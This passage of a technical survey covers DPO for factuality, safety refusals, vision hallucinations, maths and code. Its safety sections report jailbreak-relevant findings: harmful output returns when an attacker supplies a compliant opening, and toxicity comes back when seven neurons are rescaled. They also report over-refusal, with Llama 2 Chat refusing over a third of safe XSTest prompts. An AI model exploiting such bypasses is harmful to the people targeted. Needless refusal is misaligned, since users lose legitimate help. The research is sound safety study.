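Whether the models became more accurate or just stated less depends on how the researchers scored the claims. When they scored them against Wikipedia, Llama 2 stated almost six more correct facts per biography after DPO than after SFT, and almost four fewer wrong ones. The preference pairs were about other people, so the model cannot have learned these facts from them. DPO must have helped it make better use of what it already knew.

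With confidence scores, the biographies became much less informative. Llama 1's went from about 20 claims to 12, losing nearly four correct facts and about four wrong ones. This was still better than cutting at random, since about half of the dropped claims were wrong, compared with only a third of the original claims. A reader who cares most about avoiding errors may be happy with that trade, but it shows that the model became more cautious rather than more knowledgeable. On medical questions, the same method added correct facts and removed wrong ones.

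Improvements are smaller for a model already trained as an assistant. Applied to Llama 2 Chat, the Wikipedia method lowered the error rate from 23% to 18% on biographies and from 38% to 33% on medical questions, but biographies contained an average of 1.4 fewer correct facts. Training on one subject and testing on the other improved accuracy by only about two points. Most of the benefit seems to stay within the subject of the training pairs, although Tian and colleagues describe the result as generalisation across datasets.

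FactScore was used both to rank the training pairs and to measure the results, so the gains could have come from exploiting its mistakes. The 2023 version of the paper also reports ratings by humans, who each had the relevant Wikipedia article. They found that Llama 1's error rate fell from 42% to 15% on biographies and from 34% to 16% on medical answers. The medical improvement was 27 percentage points when measured with FactScore and 18 when measured by the raters, so the gain was real but the FactScore figure was probably too high.

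The writing style also got somewhat worse. Tian and colleagues noticed simpler sentences, a less conversational tone and biographies that presented accurate facts out of chronological order. In the later tests, GPT-4 rated the Wikipedia-trained model as more fluent than the SFT model in only 33% of samples, compared with 75% for the confidence-trained model. Counting facts also gives an obvious fact the same weight as an important one, so a model could improve its score by stating more obvious facts.

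Later researchers kept the basic procedure and changed the checker. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) samples ten responses per prompt, scores them with the VeriScore tool and drops any prompt that yields no suitable pair. This leaves 3,700 pairs for a DPO baseline.

### Combining accuracy with general instructions

A general assistant also has to write poems and plan holidays, where checking claims against Wikipedia makes little sense. *FLAME* (2024), from Meta, therefore separates instructions that call for facts from the rest. It argues that ordinary alignment often makes a model state more falsehoods, partly because it trains the model on unfamiliar knowledge. If a human-written answer contains a fact the model has never learned, imitating that answer teaches the model to make claims without any basis.

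For factual instructions, FLAME uses the pre-trained model's own responses as SFT examples instead of human-written ones. In the DPO stage, it ranks responses to all instructions by how well they follow the instruction, and adds pairs ranked by factual accuracy only for factual instructions. This way, creative requests don't train the model to be cautious. The approach depends on sorting the instructions correctly, but some requests, such as one for a speech about a historical figure, are both factual and creative.

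Chaduvula and colleagues instead correct existing preference data. Their method, F-DPO, labels each response as factual or not. If the chosen response is false and the rejected one is true, F-DPO swaps them. It also requires a wider reward margin when only one response is factual, and reduces to ordinary DPO when both have the same label. The training data include deliberately falsified responses. On Qwen3 8B, the hallucination rate fell from 42% to 8%, and F-DPO did better than standard DPO on all seven models tested, which had between 1 and 14 billion parameters. The hallucination rate alone does not show how much correct detail remained, so counts like those in the table above would help.

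### Training on individual sentences

All of these methods label the whole response. If the chosen biography has eight true sentences and two false ones, DPO trains the model to make all ten more probable, and to make any true sentences in the rejected biography less probable. The labels are right on average, but many individual sentences receive the wrong signal.

*Mask-DPO* (2025) removes those sentences from the loss. Since a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, this requires only a change in which tokens the sum includes. The masked reward margin is

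β Σ log[π_θ(t)/π_ref(t)] over tokens t in true sentences of the chosen response, minus β Σ log[π_θ(t)/π_ref(t)] over tokens t in false sentences of the rejected response

where π(t) is the probability of token t given the prompt and the preceding text. The model still reads the omitted sentences as context, but the loss neither rewards nor penalises them. The labels come from ANAH-v2, a model that checks responses for hallucinations sentence by sentence.

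The trained model, based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scored 77.5% for factuality when ANAH-v2 was the judge, compared with 53.4% for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and 56.8% for the method of Tian and colleagues. With FactScore as the judge, the scores were 25.6%, 21.9% and 22.7% respectively. The ranking is the same, but the lead over Tian and colleagues' method is 3 points instead of 21. The two scales differ, so the sizes of these leads are not directly comparable. However, ANAH-v2 also labelled the training data, so the FactScore result is a safer measure of what masking adds.

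### Cited literature reports

In a recent application, the model must be accurate relative to supplied documents instead of general knowledge. Ai2's *AstaBrief-8B*, a model with 8 billion parameters, takes a research question and excerpts from scientific papers and writes a report with citations. Ai2 trained it using only SFT and DPO on a fixed dataset, without online reinforcement learning. Wiggers (2026) explains in *Open-sourcing AstaBrief, the fast report-generation model in Asta* that such a model has to preserve what the evidence supports "rather than quietly broadening a study's conclusions".

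The preference data consist of real user questions, each with two reports written by models from a set of seven larger ones, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Some models worked in a single step and others through a longer pipeline. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 judged each pair, and Ai2 kept only the pairs on which they agreed. Ai2 reports 95% agreement between its AI judges and human preferences, compared with roughly 60% between GPT-4 and individual annotators in UltraFeedback. However, the two figures come from different tasks, and differences between reports may be easier to see.

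Requiring two judges to agree should remove many arbitrary labels. However, both judges also wrote some of the reports, and any preference they share, such as one for confident synthesis, remains in the labels. Ai2 has released both the SFT checkpoint and the final model, so other researchers can run them on the same questions and measure what DPO contributed.

That comparison would need to be made claim by claim. Wu (2026), in *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, broke the output of several report-writing systems into claims and checked each against the retrieved evidence. Strong systems omitted key evidence and attributed claims to the wrong sources even when their scores on general grading rubrics remained stable. A judge that compares whole reports could miss the same faults when labelling training pairs. Wu's new writing procedure, which extracts facts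 from the sources before drafting each section from them, cut hallucinations by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5. The audit could also be used to rank pairs for DPO, much as FactScore was for biographies.

### Pairs of refusals and harmful answers

For safety training, developers collect harmful requests, such as requests for instructions to make a weapon, and pair a response that complies with one that refuses. The harmful response may come from a model without safety training or from a safety-trained model that someone has jailbroken. Better refusals also explain the problem or offer safe help. Annotators often label helpfulness and safety separately, because a detailed answer to a dangerous question can be more helpful than a refusal even when the refusal should be preferred.

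These pairs are easy to classify by style. If 90% of the chosen responses and only 5% of the rejected ones are refusals, looking only for a refusal will identify the chosen response 92.5% of the time, by Curci and colleagues' formula for stylistic shortcuts. A model that learns this shortcut will refuse too much. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest* to detect this behaviour, using 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Llama 2 Chat 70B fully refused more than a third of them.

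The usual remedy for false refusals is to add borderline prompts for which the helpful answer is the chosen response and the refusal is the rejected one. If refusals are equally common among chosen and rejected responses, a refusal alone no longer predicts the label, and the model has to base its response on the request. Meta used both harmful and borderline prompts for Llama 3 and tuned their proportions for each model size, measuring harmful answers and false refusals together. Either measure alone is misleading, since a model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer.

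In some runs, DPO on refusals has made a model refuse less, because probability moved from the chosen refusal to responses outside the preference pair. General preference data do not guarantee safety either, since Olmo 3.1 32B scored lower on safety after DPO.

### SafeDPO

Earlier methods that treated helpfulness and safety separately trained one model to predict reward and another to predict harm, then ran PPO with both. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) gets a similar effect from a small change to the data and the loss. It starts from the penalised objective that underlies DPO and adds the condition that the model must never produce an unsafe response, which is equivalent to giving every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity. The optimal model reweights each response by exp(r(x,y)/β), so unsafe responses get zero probability, while safe ones keep their probabilities relative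 to one another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a safe response then beats an unsafe one with certainty, regardless of which one annotators found more helpful.

SafeDPO swaps the labels when the chosen response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, and discards pairs in which both are unsafe. Pairs of safe responses keep their helpfulness labels. For a safe response paired with an unsafe one, the loss becomes −log σ(margin − Δ), where the offset Δ is positive. With Δ = 2, such a pair has a weight of 0.88 instead of 0.5 at the start of training, so it influences the model more. F-DPO applies the same label swap and offset to factual errors.

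SafeDPO performed competitively with the more complex methods in both helpfulness and safety. But the guarantee of zero unsafe output applies only to the theoretical optimum with perfect labels, and a model trained on a finite dataset will not reach that optimum. The rule also treats a blunt refusal and a careful, safe answer as equally safe. The model can learn to prefer the careful answer only from pairs in which both responses are safe, so a dataset with few such pairs risks needless refusals.

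### Requests that include images

A vision-language model takes images as well as text, so a request can be dangerous because of the picture even when its words are harmless. For example, a user might ask "How do I make this?" about a photo of a bomb. Safety training on text alone may not cover such cases.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built *SPA-VL* for this purpose. It contains 100,788 examples, each with an image, a question, a chosen response and a rejected one, and spans 53 subcategories of harm. Twelve open and proprietary models wrote the responses, and GPT-4V chose between them. After DPO on this dataset, the open model LLaVA 1.5 7B gave harmful answers to very few test prompts, and PPO had a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues report that helpfulness also improved. A model with low harm scores still needs a matching test on harmless images, for the same reason as in text. Preference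 pairs can also target a separate problem, factual errors about what an image shows.

### What happens to the harmful behaviour

A model that stops producing harmful text may have lost the ability to do so, or may still have the ability but no longer use it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, using GPT-2 Medium and toxic language such as insults and swearing. They built 24,576 preference pairs from Wikipedia text, each with an ordinary continuation as the chosen response and one steered towards toxicity as the rejected response. DPO lowered the average toxicity score on difficult prompts from 0.45 to 0.21, on a scale from 0 to 1, with little damage to the model's general predictions.

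Lee and colleagues looked at the model's neurons to see what DPO had changed. Each neuron in the layers they studied has a key vector, which determines the inputs that activate it, and a value vector, which it adds to the model's internal state when active. Some value vectors make toxic words more probable. DPO left these vectors almost untouched. Instead, it made small changes across the network that shifted the internal state so that it activated the toxic neurons less often. The model had kept its capacity for toxic output but learned to bypass it, and when Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten, the toxicity score returned to about 0.46.

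Later work supports the bypass but not the explanation that DPO works mainly by dampening toxic neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, examined GPT-2 Medium and three larger models with up to 8 billion parameters. Reduced activation in toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity. Most of the drop came from small shifts across many other neurons, some of which promoted toxicity less and some of which opposed it more. The researchers reproduced the reduction by editing activations directly, without changing any weights.

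*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports a related weakness. Safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, where a refusal normally begins, so the model often continues with the harmful answer if an attacker supplies a compliant opening. Developers who release a model's weights therefore cannot rely on DPO to prevent harmful behaviour, since anyone with the weights can edit activations, supply the opening words or train the model further.

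## Mathematics, reasoning and code

In mathematics and programming, automatic checks can produce preference labels with almost no human effort. But each label covers a whole response, which may be thousands of tokens long and contain only one mistake. Ordinary DPO brought small gains on such tasks in 2024 and sometimes worsened performance. Researchers have since tried generating new pairs over several rounds, comparing individual steps, and pairing responses of very unequal quality.

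### Why whole-answer pairs give a weak signal

Suppose a rejected solution has eight steps and makes its first mistake in the sixth. DPO on whole responses lowers the probability of the five correct steps along with the wrong one. If the chosen response reached the right answer by luck, training also reinforces its faulty steps. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) found in *Step-DPO* that models trained this way remained poor at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones on held-out pairs, and that the reward margin soon levelled off.

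Some of this noise should average out over many pairs. If a model sets up an equation in the same way in nearly every attempt, that step appears about equally often in chosen and rejected responses, so the updates that raise and lower its probability roughly cancel. Mistakes appear mostly in rejected responses, so the updates mostly lower their probability. This only works if the pairs come from the model being trained, since another model's habits may differ between right and wrong solutions for unrelated reasons.

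### Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimisation

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) kept whole-answer pairs but collected new ones after each round of training. They started from Llama 2 70B Chat and the roughly 7,500 training problems in GSM8K. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and a program compared the final answers with the answer key. The researchers then formed ten pairs per problem, each with a right and a wrong solution. They counted the dataset's human-written solution among the right ones, so even the hardest problems had one. This produced 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round.

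After each round, the updated model wrote new solutions to the same problems and served as the reference model for the next round. The loss adds a likelihood term to ordinary DPO:

L = L_DPO − α · log π_θ(y_c|x) / |y_c|

where |y_c| is the length of the chosen response in tokens. Pang and colleagues used α = 1, with β = 0.1 for GSM8K. They ran four rounds on GSM8K and three on MATH, where each round had about 75,000 pairs. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

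| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 55.6 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 16.8 |
| Ordinary DPO | 61.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then ordinary DPO | 60.3 | 10.5 |
| New method, round 1 | 73.1 | 17.7 |
| Round 2 | 78.0 | 19.9 |
| Round 3 | 81.1 | 20.8 |
| Round 4 | 81.6 | – |

Ordinary DPO did worse than imitation of the correct solutions. The likelihood term accounts for most of the difference in the first round, since both methods used the same pairs. The term may not always be needed. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) found that a similar term lowered results, and suggested that it helps mainly when SFT has left the model undertrained.

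Doubling the number of first-round pairs raised the GSM8K score from 73.1 to only 74.8, whereas a second round with freshly generated pairs raised it to 78.0. But the gains shrank quickly in later rounds, partly because the model produced fewer wrong solutions to build pairs from as it improved. Pang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature in later rounds to get enough wrong solutions, but on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the number of usable pairs still fell from 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000. Accuracy there rose from 77.8% to 86.7%, even though some chosen solutions must have contained bad reasoning, since a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

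On hard problems, a model may need many attempts to produce one correct solution. In *Building Math Agents*, a version of Gemma 7B scored 49.2% on MATH with six samples per problem and 51.2% with twelve. Using 30 samples brought no further gain on MATH and only 0.4 points on GSM8K.

### Step-DPO

Lai and colleagues instead built each preference pair around the first wrong step in a solution. They had a model solve problems in numbered steps and kept the solutions with wrong final answers. GPT-4 or a person then identified the first wrong step, which became the rejected response. To get the chosen response, the researchers gave the model the problem and its own correct steps before the error, and sampled several continuations. They took the first new step from continuations that reached the right answer, and removed any such steps that were themselves wrong.

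If p stands for the correct steps so far, s_c for the chosen step and s_r for the rejected one, the loss is

L = −log σ( β log[π_θ(s_c|x,p)/π_ref(s_c|x,p)] − β log[π_θ(s_r|x,p)/π_ref(s_r|x,p)] )

This is ordinary DPO with a longer prompt and shorter responses. Including p in both responses would not change the loss, because its log-probability would appear in both terms and cancel. The loss therefore neither rewards nor penalises the shared steps.

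One of the published pairs comes from a problem about remainders. It asks for the smallest positive integer x such that x + 4609 and 2104 leave the same remainder when divided by 12. In its first three steps, the model correctly works out that x must differ from 2104 − 4609 = −2505 by a multiple of 12. The pair consists of two versions of step 4:

| Response | Step 4 |
|---|---|
| Chosen | Divide −2505 by 12, which gives −208 with remainder −9, then add 12 to get 3 |
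| Rejected | Add 12 until the result is positive: −2505 + 12 × 210 = 30 |

From 30, the model went on to the wrong answer, 6, instead of the right answer, 3. With whole-answer pairs, DPO would also have made the three correct steps less probable, but here it affects only the fourth step.

Even this pair is imperfect. The rejected step uses a valid method, adding multiples of 12, and its only error is the sum, which should be 15. From 15 the model could still have reached 3. The loss lowers the probability of the whole step, so the model partly learns to prefer division to repeated addition.

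With about 10,000 such pairs and fewer than 500 training steps, Lai and colleagues improved models from several families.

| Starting model | MATH before | MATH after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B, SFT | 54.8 | 55.8 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, SFT | 56.9 | 59.5 | 92.2 | 93.3 |
| Qwen2 72B, SFT | 61.7 | 64.7 | 92.9 | 93.9 |
| Qwen2 72B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.8 | 92.4 | 94.0 |

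The direct comparison with ordinary DPO used 5,000 pairs. On MATH, the 72B SFT model scored 62.5 with ordinary DPO and 64.1 with Step-DPO, while the 7B model scored 55.0 and 55.8. The MATH test has 5,000 problems, so a score near 60% has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. The advantage at 72B is probably real, but the one at 7B could be due to chance. The finding that the model's own corrections work better than GPT-4's could also be due to chance, since the scores were 55.8 and 55.1.

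The choice of prompt affected Qwen2 72B Instruct's MATH score more than Step-DPO training did. Lai and colleagues list a score of 59.7% for the model, but measured 69.4% with their own prompt. On the 2024 AIME, a much harder competition, Step-DPO lowered the number of problems the model solved from five to four out of 30.

Later methods are meant to use more of each solution. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) trains a separate model to score every step and weights all of them in the loss. *GPO* (2025) concentrates on critical steps, and its version of DPO beat ordinary DPO by 1 to 7 points in seven comparisons. It also gives a theoretical reason for working step by step. A step's advantage, A, is how much it raises the expected reward compared with a typical step from the same point. If the reference model generates both continuations and the preference labels follow A, step-level DPO has the same optimum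 as a reinforcement learning objective that multiplies each step's log-probability by exp(A/β), which gives useful steps more weight than routine ones.

A is difficult to estimate. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes tree search and judgements by stronger models as common ways to estimate it. Both take a lot of compute, and a judge that locates the first error in the wrong place produces a misleading preference pair.

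### Code and unit tests

Pairing a program that passes its unit tests with one that fails is simple when tests exist, but many programming tasks come without any. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CodeDPO*, therefore had a model write both the programs and the tests, 15 of each per task, and rank them against each other. Every program and test starts with a score of 1. In each round, the scores change as follows:

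new program score = (1 − d) · old score + d · (sum of the scores of the tests it passes)

new test score = (1 − d) · old score + d · (sum of the scores of the programs that pass it)

In a small example with d = 0.5, program A passes tests 1 and 2, program B passes only test 1, and program C passes only test 3. After one round, B and C both still score 1, but test 1 rises to 1.5 because two programs pass it. After the second round, A scores 2, B scores 1.25 and C scores 1. B now ranks above C because more programs pass its test. Zhang and colleagues used d = 0.85 and ten rounds.

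This resembles minimum Bayes risk decoding in translation and has the same weakness. If most of the model's programs and tests reflect the same misreading of a task, they agree with one another and a wrong program is selected.

Zhang and colleagues also built pairs for speed by timing programs on the tests that the top-ranked program passed. They produced 93,000 pairs for correctness and 21,000 for speed for about $80. They added a likelihood term to the loss, as Pang and colleagues did. After SFT and then DPO, DeepSeekCoder 6.7B solved 83.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard set of short Python tasks. Small fluctuations in timing can reverse a label, so *SkelDPO* (2026) runs each program 50 times and treats the measurement as stable only if the standard deviation is below 1% of the mean.

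DPO may do much less for a code model that has already had thorough post-training. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used DPO as a baseline for Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B Instruct, with programs labelled by whether they passed the tests. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Before | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
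| HumanEval | 68.9 | 69.5 |
| HumanEval+ (stricter tests) | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| MBPP | 66.4 | 66.4 |
| MBPP+ (stricter tests) | 55.6 | 56.3 |
| BigCodeBench, full | 24.0 | 24.5 |
| BigCodeBench, hard | 5.4 | 5.4 |

HumanEval has 164 problems, so the gain there is one more solved problem. Nechnech and colleagues attribute the limited improvement to the coarse signal, since a program that fails one edge case gets the same label as one that is wrong throughout. The light training may also be responsible, because they updated only a small set of added parameters and trained for one epoch at a tenth of the learning rate that Zhang and colleagues used.

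One method for code treats each function as a step. A larger model splits a correct solution into functions, and the model in training fills in the function bodies. To label a function, the researchers insert it into the correct program and run tests written for that function alone. They then train with Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of pairs. Adding the function labels raised the 1.5B model's score on the hard BigCodeBench tasks by a relative 11.5% compared with KTO on whole programs, which is less than one percentage point from a base near 5%. Labelling the functions with an AI judge instead of tests made the results worse because the judge reported too many failures.

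### Olmo 3 Think

By late 2025 most developers of open reasoning models had left out preference training. *Olmo 3* (November 2025) restored it for Olmo 3 Think, which writes a long chain of reasoning before each answer. The DPO stage came after SFT on about 2.3 million examples and before reinforcement learning.

The developers used 200,000 prompts. For each one, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen reasoning and answer, and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones, both in thinking mode. In this method, called delta learning, no judge compares the responses. The developers removed chosen responses that named other AI models or covered irrelevant topics, but left the rejected responses unfiltered because they thought a faulty one might provide a useful contrast. Experiments with long reasoning require a lot of compute, so they tested mixtures of prompts on the non-reasoning model first and tried only the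 best three with reasoning. Training lasted at most one epoch.

Each pair compares whole answers, and the answers are very long, which should make the training signal weak. The difference in ability between the two models probably compensates for this. Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on ten benchmarks and Qwen3 0.6B averaged 35.1, so the smaller model's rejected reasoning is likely to be poor in many places, and lowering the probability of all of it does less harm.

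The developers tested whether the chosen responses alone were enough by training an early version of the 7B model on them with SFT. Its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5, and it did worse on all ten benchmarks. DPO on the pairs raised the average to 72.9, with gains of 7.5 points on AIME 2025 and 5.6 on LiveCodeBench, although scores fell on three benchmarks.

*Olmo 3* suggests that the Qwen3 responses were weaker than the data the model had already seen. This is a little surprising, since Qwen3 32B scores far above the 7B model on nearly every benchmark. The prompts may partly explain it. Only about a fifth of them come from the mathematics and coding sets, and imitating answers to the rest could have made the model reason less carefully than it had learned to in SFT, though the developers did not test this.

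The next table shows the final models at each stage. The reinforcement learning stage mostly used verifiable rewards (RLVR), but an AI judge scored general chat. Olmo 3.1 continued the 32B run from 750 steps to 2,300.

| Benchmark | 7B: SFT | 7B: DPO | 7B: RLVR | 32B: SFT | 32B: DPO | 32B: RLVR | 32B: longer RLVR (3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
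| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| MMLU | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

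DPO produced most of the improvement in programming, and reinforcement learning added little. But DPO lowered scores on IFEval, which tests how well models follow exact instructions, at both model sizes, and reinforcement learning then raised them by 8 to 12 points.

### Reinforcement learning after DPO

The Olmo developers also ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning from both the SFT and DPO versions of the 7B model. The averages cover ten benchmarks.

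| Starting point | Before | After RLVR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 71.9 | 1.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 | 1.4 |

In *Olmo 3*, applying DPO before reinforcement learning led to a higher final average score, but the gain from reinforcement learning itself was slightly smaller, although the paper describes it as greater. The model with DPO was 2.6 points ahead before reinforcement learning and 2.2 points ahead afterwards. About a third of the remaining lead comes from GPQA, the noisiest benchmark in the set, and each figure comes from a single run. There is still a good case for including DPO, but nobody has shown that the lead would last through a run as long as that of Olmo 3.1.

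A plausible reason that DPO prepares a model well for GRPO is that it makes the model more likely to solve a problem at least once in a group of attempts. GRPO compares responses to the same problem, so a group in which every response fails provides no training signal. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of eight responses has a 15% chance of containing at least one success, compared with 57% if the model solves it 10% of the time. On AIME problems, the DPO model was more likely than the SFT model to find a correct answer at least once, even with 32 attempts. DPO had therefore increased the number of problems that reinforcement learning could use, as well as making the model more consistent on those it could already solve.

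### The role of DPO in 2026

Most reasoning models are now trained without DPO. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning as the dominant recipe since DeepSeek-R1, and *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls the same two stages typical. In the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), SFT is followed by four stages of reinforcement learning, the last of which covers chat and style, for which developers often use DPO. One reason for the shift is that DPO on a fixed dataset cannot discover new solutions, which *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) lists first among DPO's limitations.

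Developers who keep DPO usually use it as a short stage alongside a much longer reinforcement learning run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends placing DPO before reinforcement learning when training agents that act for users. It argues that a model needs to learn taste and safety first, because reinforcement learning will otherwise teach it to drop politeness or a safeguard for a slightly higher completion rate.

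The Olmo 3 results support this order only in part. DPO raised the 32B model's AlpacaEval score from 69.1 to 78.6, but it fell back to 69.1 during reinforcement learning. The safety score rose from 65.3 after DPO to 83.6 in Olmo 3.1. Preferences learned before reinforcement learning can fade during it, so developers who care about chat quality may do better to run DPO afterwards, the order used for Ministral 3 and Apertus 1.5.

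DPO can also make a model more dependable on problems it already solves. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trains models to reason in a formal language that a logic solver can check, using SFT and then DPO. At 4 billion parameters, the SFT and DPO versions both solved 7,213 problems at least once. Only the DPO version solved another 25, and only the SFT version solved another 8. At 27 billion, DPO raised the share of problems solved on all four attempts by 1.2 percentage points and the share of verified correct answers by 4.6 points.

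## Reducing false statements about images

Reducing false statements about images is the most studied use of DPO outside plain text. A description of a photograph is much harder for a program to check than the answer to a mathematics problem, so researchers who apply DPO to vision-language models depend on people or other models to find the false statements. DPO can greatly reduce these hallucinations, but the result depends at least as much on the source of the preference pairs as on the loss. Some of the most accurate models also describe less of what the image shows.

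### How the models work and why they hallucinate

A typical vision-language model has three parts. A visual encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, and a connecting module converts these into the form a language model uses to represent words. The language model takes the converted vectors and the user's text as input and generates a response. In LLaVA 1.5, the open model from 2023 on which most researchers test their methods, the encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The language model is Vicuna, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The developers trained LLaVA 1.5 on 558,000 image–text pairs and then on 665,000 instruction examples. For DPO, the image m becomes part of the prompt, so π(y|x) becomes π(y|m,x).

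Some hallucinations come from the training data. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, point out that web captions often mention things the picture does not show. ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote much of the instruction data from text annotations, which introduced further errors. Even a correct caption can become false if random cropping during training removes an object it mentions.

Models also describe objects that are missing from an image but typical of that kind of scene. Yu and colleagues measured how often models falsely mentioned ten objects common in living rooms, such as books and chairs. LLaVA 1.5's rate was 25.2% across all test images but 41.8% for living rooms. For OpenAI's GPT-4V, the rate rose from 8.2% to 19.4%.

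In other cases, the model seems to attend to the right part of the image and still answer wrongly. Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, used LLaVA 1.5's attention weights to find the parts of each image that most influenced the model, and magnified them. Its score on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, rose from 49.3 to 58.1. They conclude that models often fail to rely on evidence they have already located. However, magnification also gives the encoder more pixels, so the original errors could have come from low resolution instead. The gains were largest on tests that involve reading, where fine detail matters most.

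### What the benchmarks measure

CHAIR compares the objects that a description mentions with those that human annotators found in the image. It has two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = false object mentions / all object mentions

CHAIRₛ = descriptions with at least one false object / all descriptions

Most researchers take both figures from Object HalBench, a test with 300 detailed descriptions. Leaving things out of a description doesn't worsen either figure, and shorter descriptions tend to get better CHAIRₛ scores. If each object mention has a 5% chance of being false, a description with ten mentions has a 40% chance of containing at least one false object, compared with 26% for a description with six.

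AMBER also measures coverage, the share of annotated objects that a description mentions. It uses 1,004 images and reports a version of CHAIR and a hallucination rate, the share of descriptions that contain a hallucination. Another part of AMBER consists of more than 14,000 yes-or-no questions.

POPE consists only of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present in an image. Its hardest set includes questions about absent objects that often appear with the ones in the image. A model can raise its precision, the share of its "yes" answers that are correct, by answering "yes" less often.

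MMHal-Bench covers a wider range of errors with 96 questions of eight types, such as counting, comparison and false premises. GPT-4 scores each answer from 0 to 6, and any answer below 3 counts as hallucinated. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not detect hallucinations reliably because the annotations it relies on are incomplete, so they used human raters instead. With only 96 questions, a hallucination rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

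### Where the preference pairs come from

In RLHF-V, annotators correct responses instead of ranking them. Ranking two long descriptions is often hard because each may be right about some things and wrong about others. Yu and colleagues had Muffin, a vision-language model built on a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, respond to 1,400 prompts, and annotators rewrote only the false segments. The corrected text became the chosen response and the original the rejected one. The corrected responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

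The researchers also gave the corrected segments more weight in the loss. In place of a response's log-probability, they used

(1/N) · [Σ log π(t) over unchanged tokens + γ · Σ log π(t) over corrected tokens]

where γ = 5 and N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones. Dividing by N stops longer responses from getting higher scores.

On Object HalBench, the share of descriptions with a false object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. Human annotators also checked answers to 146 prompts from Object HalBench and MMHal-Bench, and the share with any hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. About half of the drop in the human evaluation came from an earlier step, in which Yu and colleagues lowered the rate to 65.1% by fine-tuning Muffin on VQAv2, a set of short questions about images with human answers. The extra weight on corrections made little difference, since plain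 DPO on the same pairs gave 57.5%, or three more hallucinated responses out of 146. With only 200 corrections, the model hallucinated about as often as one trained on roughly ten times as many ranked pairs from another project.

Developers can also leave the ranking to a stronger model, as in the VLFeedback dataset. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how 12 vision-language models answered a varied set of instructions and GPT-4V rated their answers. DPO on this data turned Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Chat into a model called Silkie. The procedure closely resembles UltraFeedback's and aims to improve general ability as well as accuracy.

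POVID has GPT-4V insert errors into correct answers. It also uses blurred images to produce rejected responses that expose the model's own tendency to hallucinate (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*).

RLAIF-V checks each claim separately, much like the methods for biographies and medical answers. The model being trained writes several responses to each prompt. RLAIF-V then splits each response into sentences, turns each sentence into a question, and uses an open model to score how trustworthy the sentence is. The total scores determine which response becomes the chosen one.

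The table shows results before and after training, in percent. The figures for POVID and RLAIF-V come from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which retested both models with the same procedure.

| Method | Data size | Starting model | Object HalBench, CHAIRₛ | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
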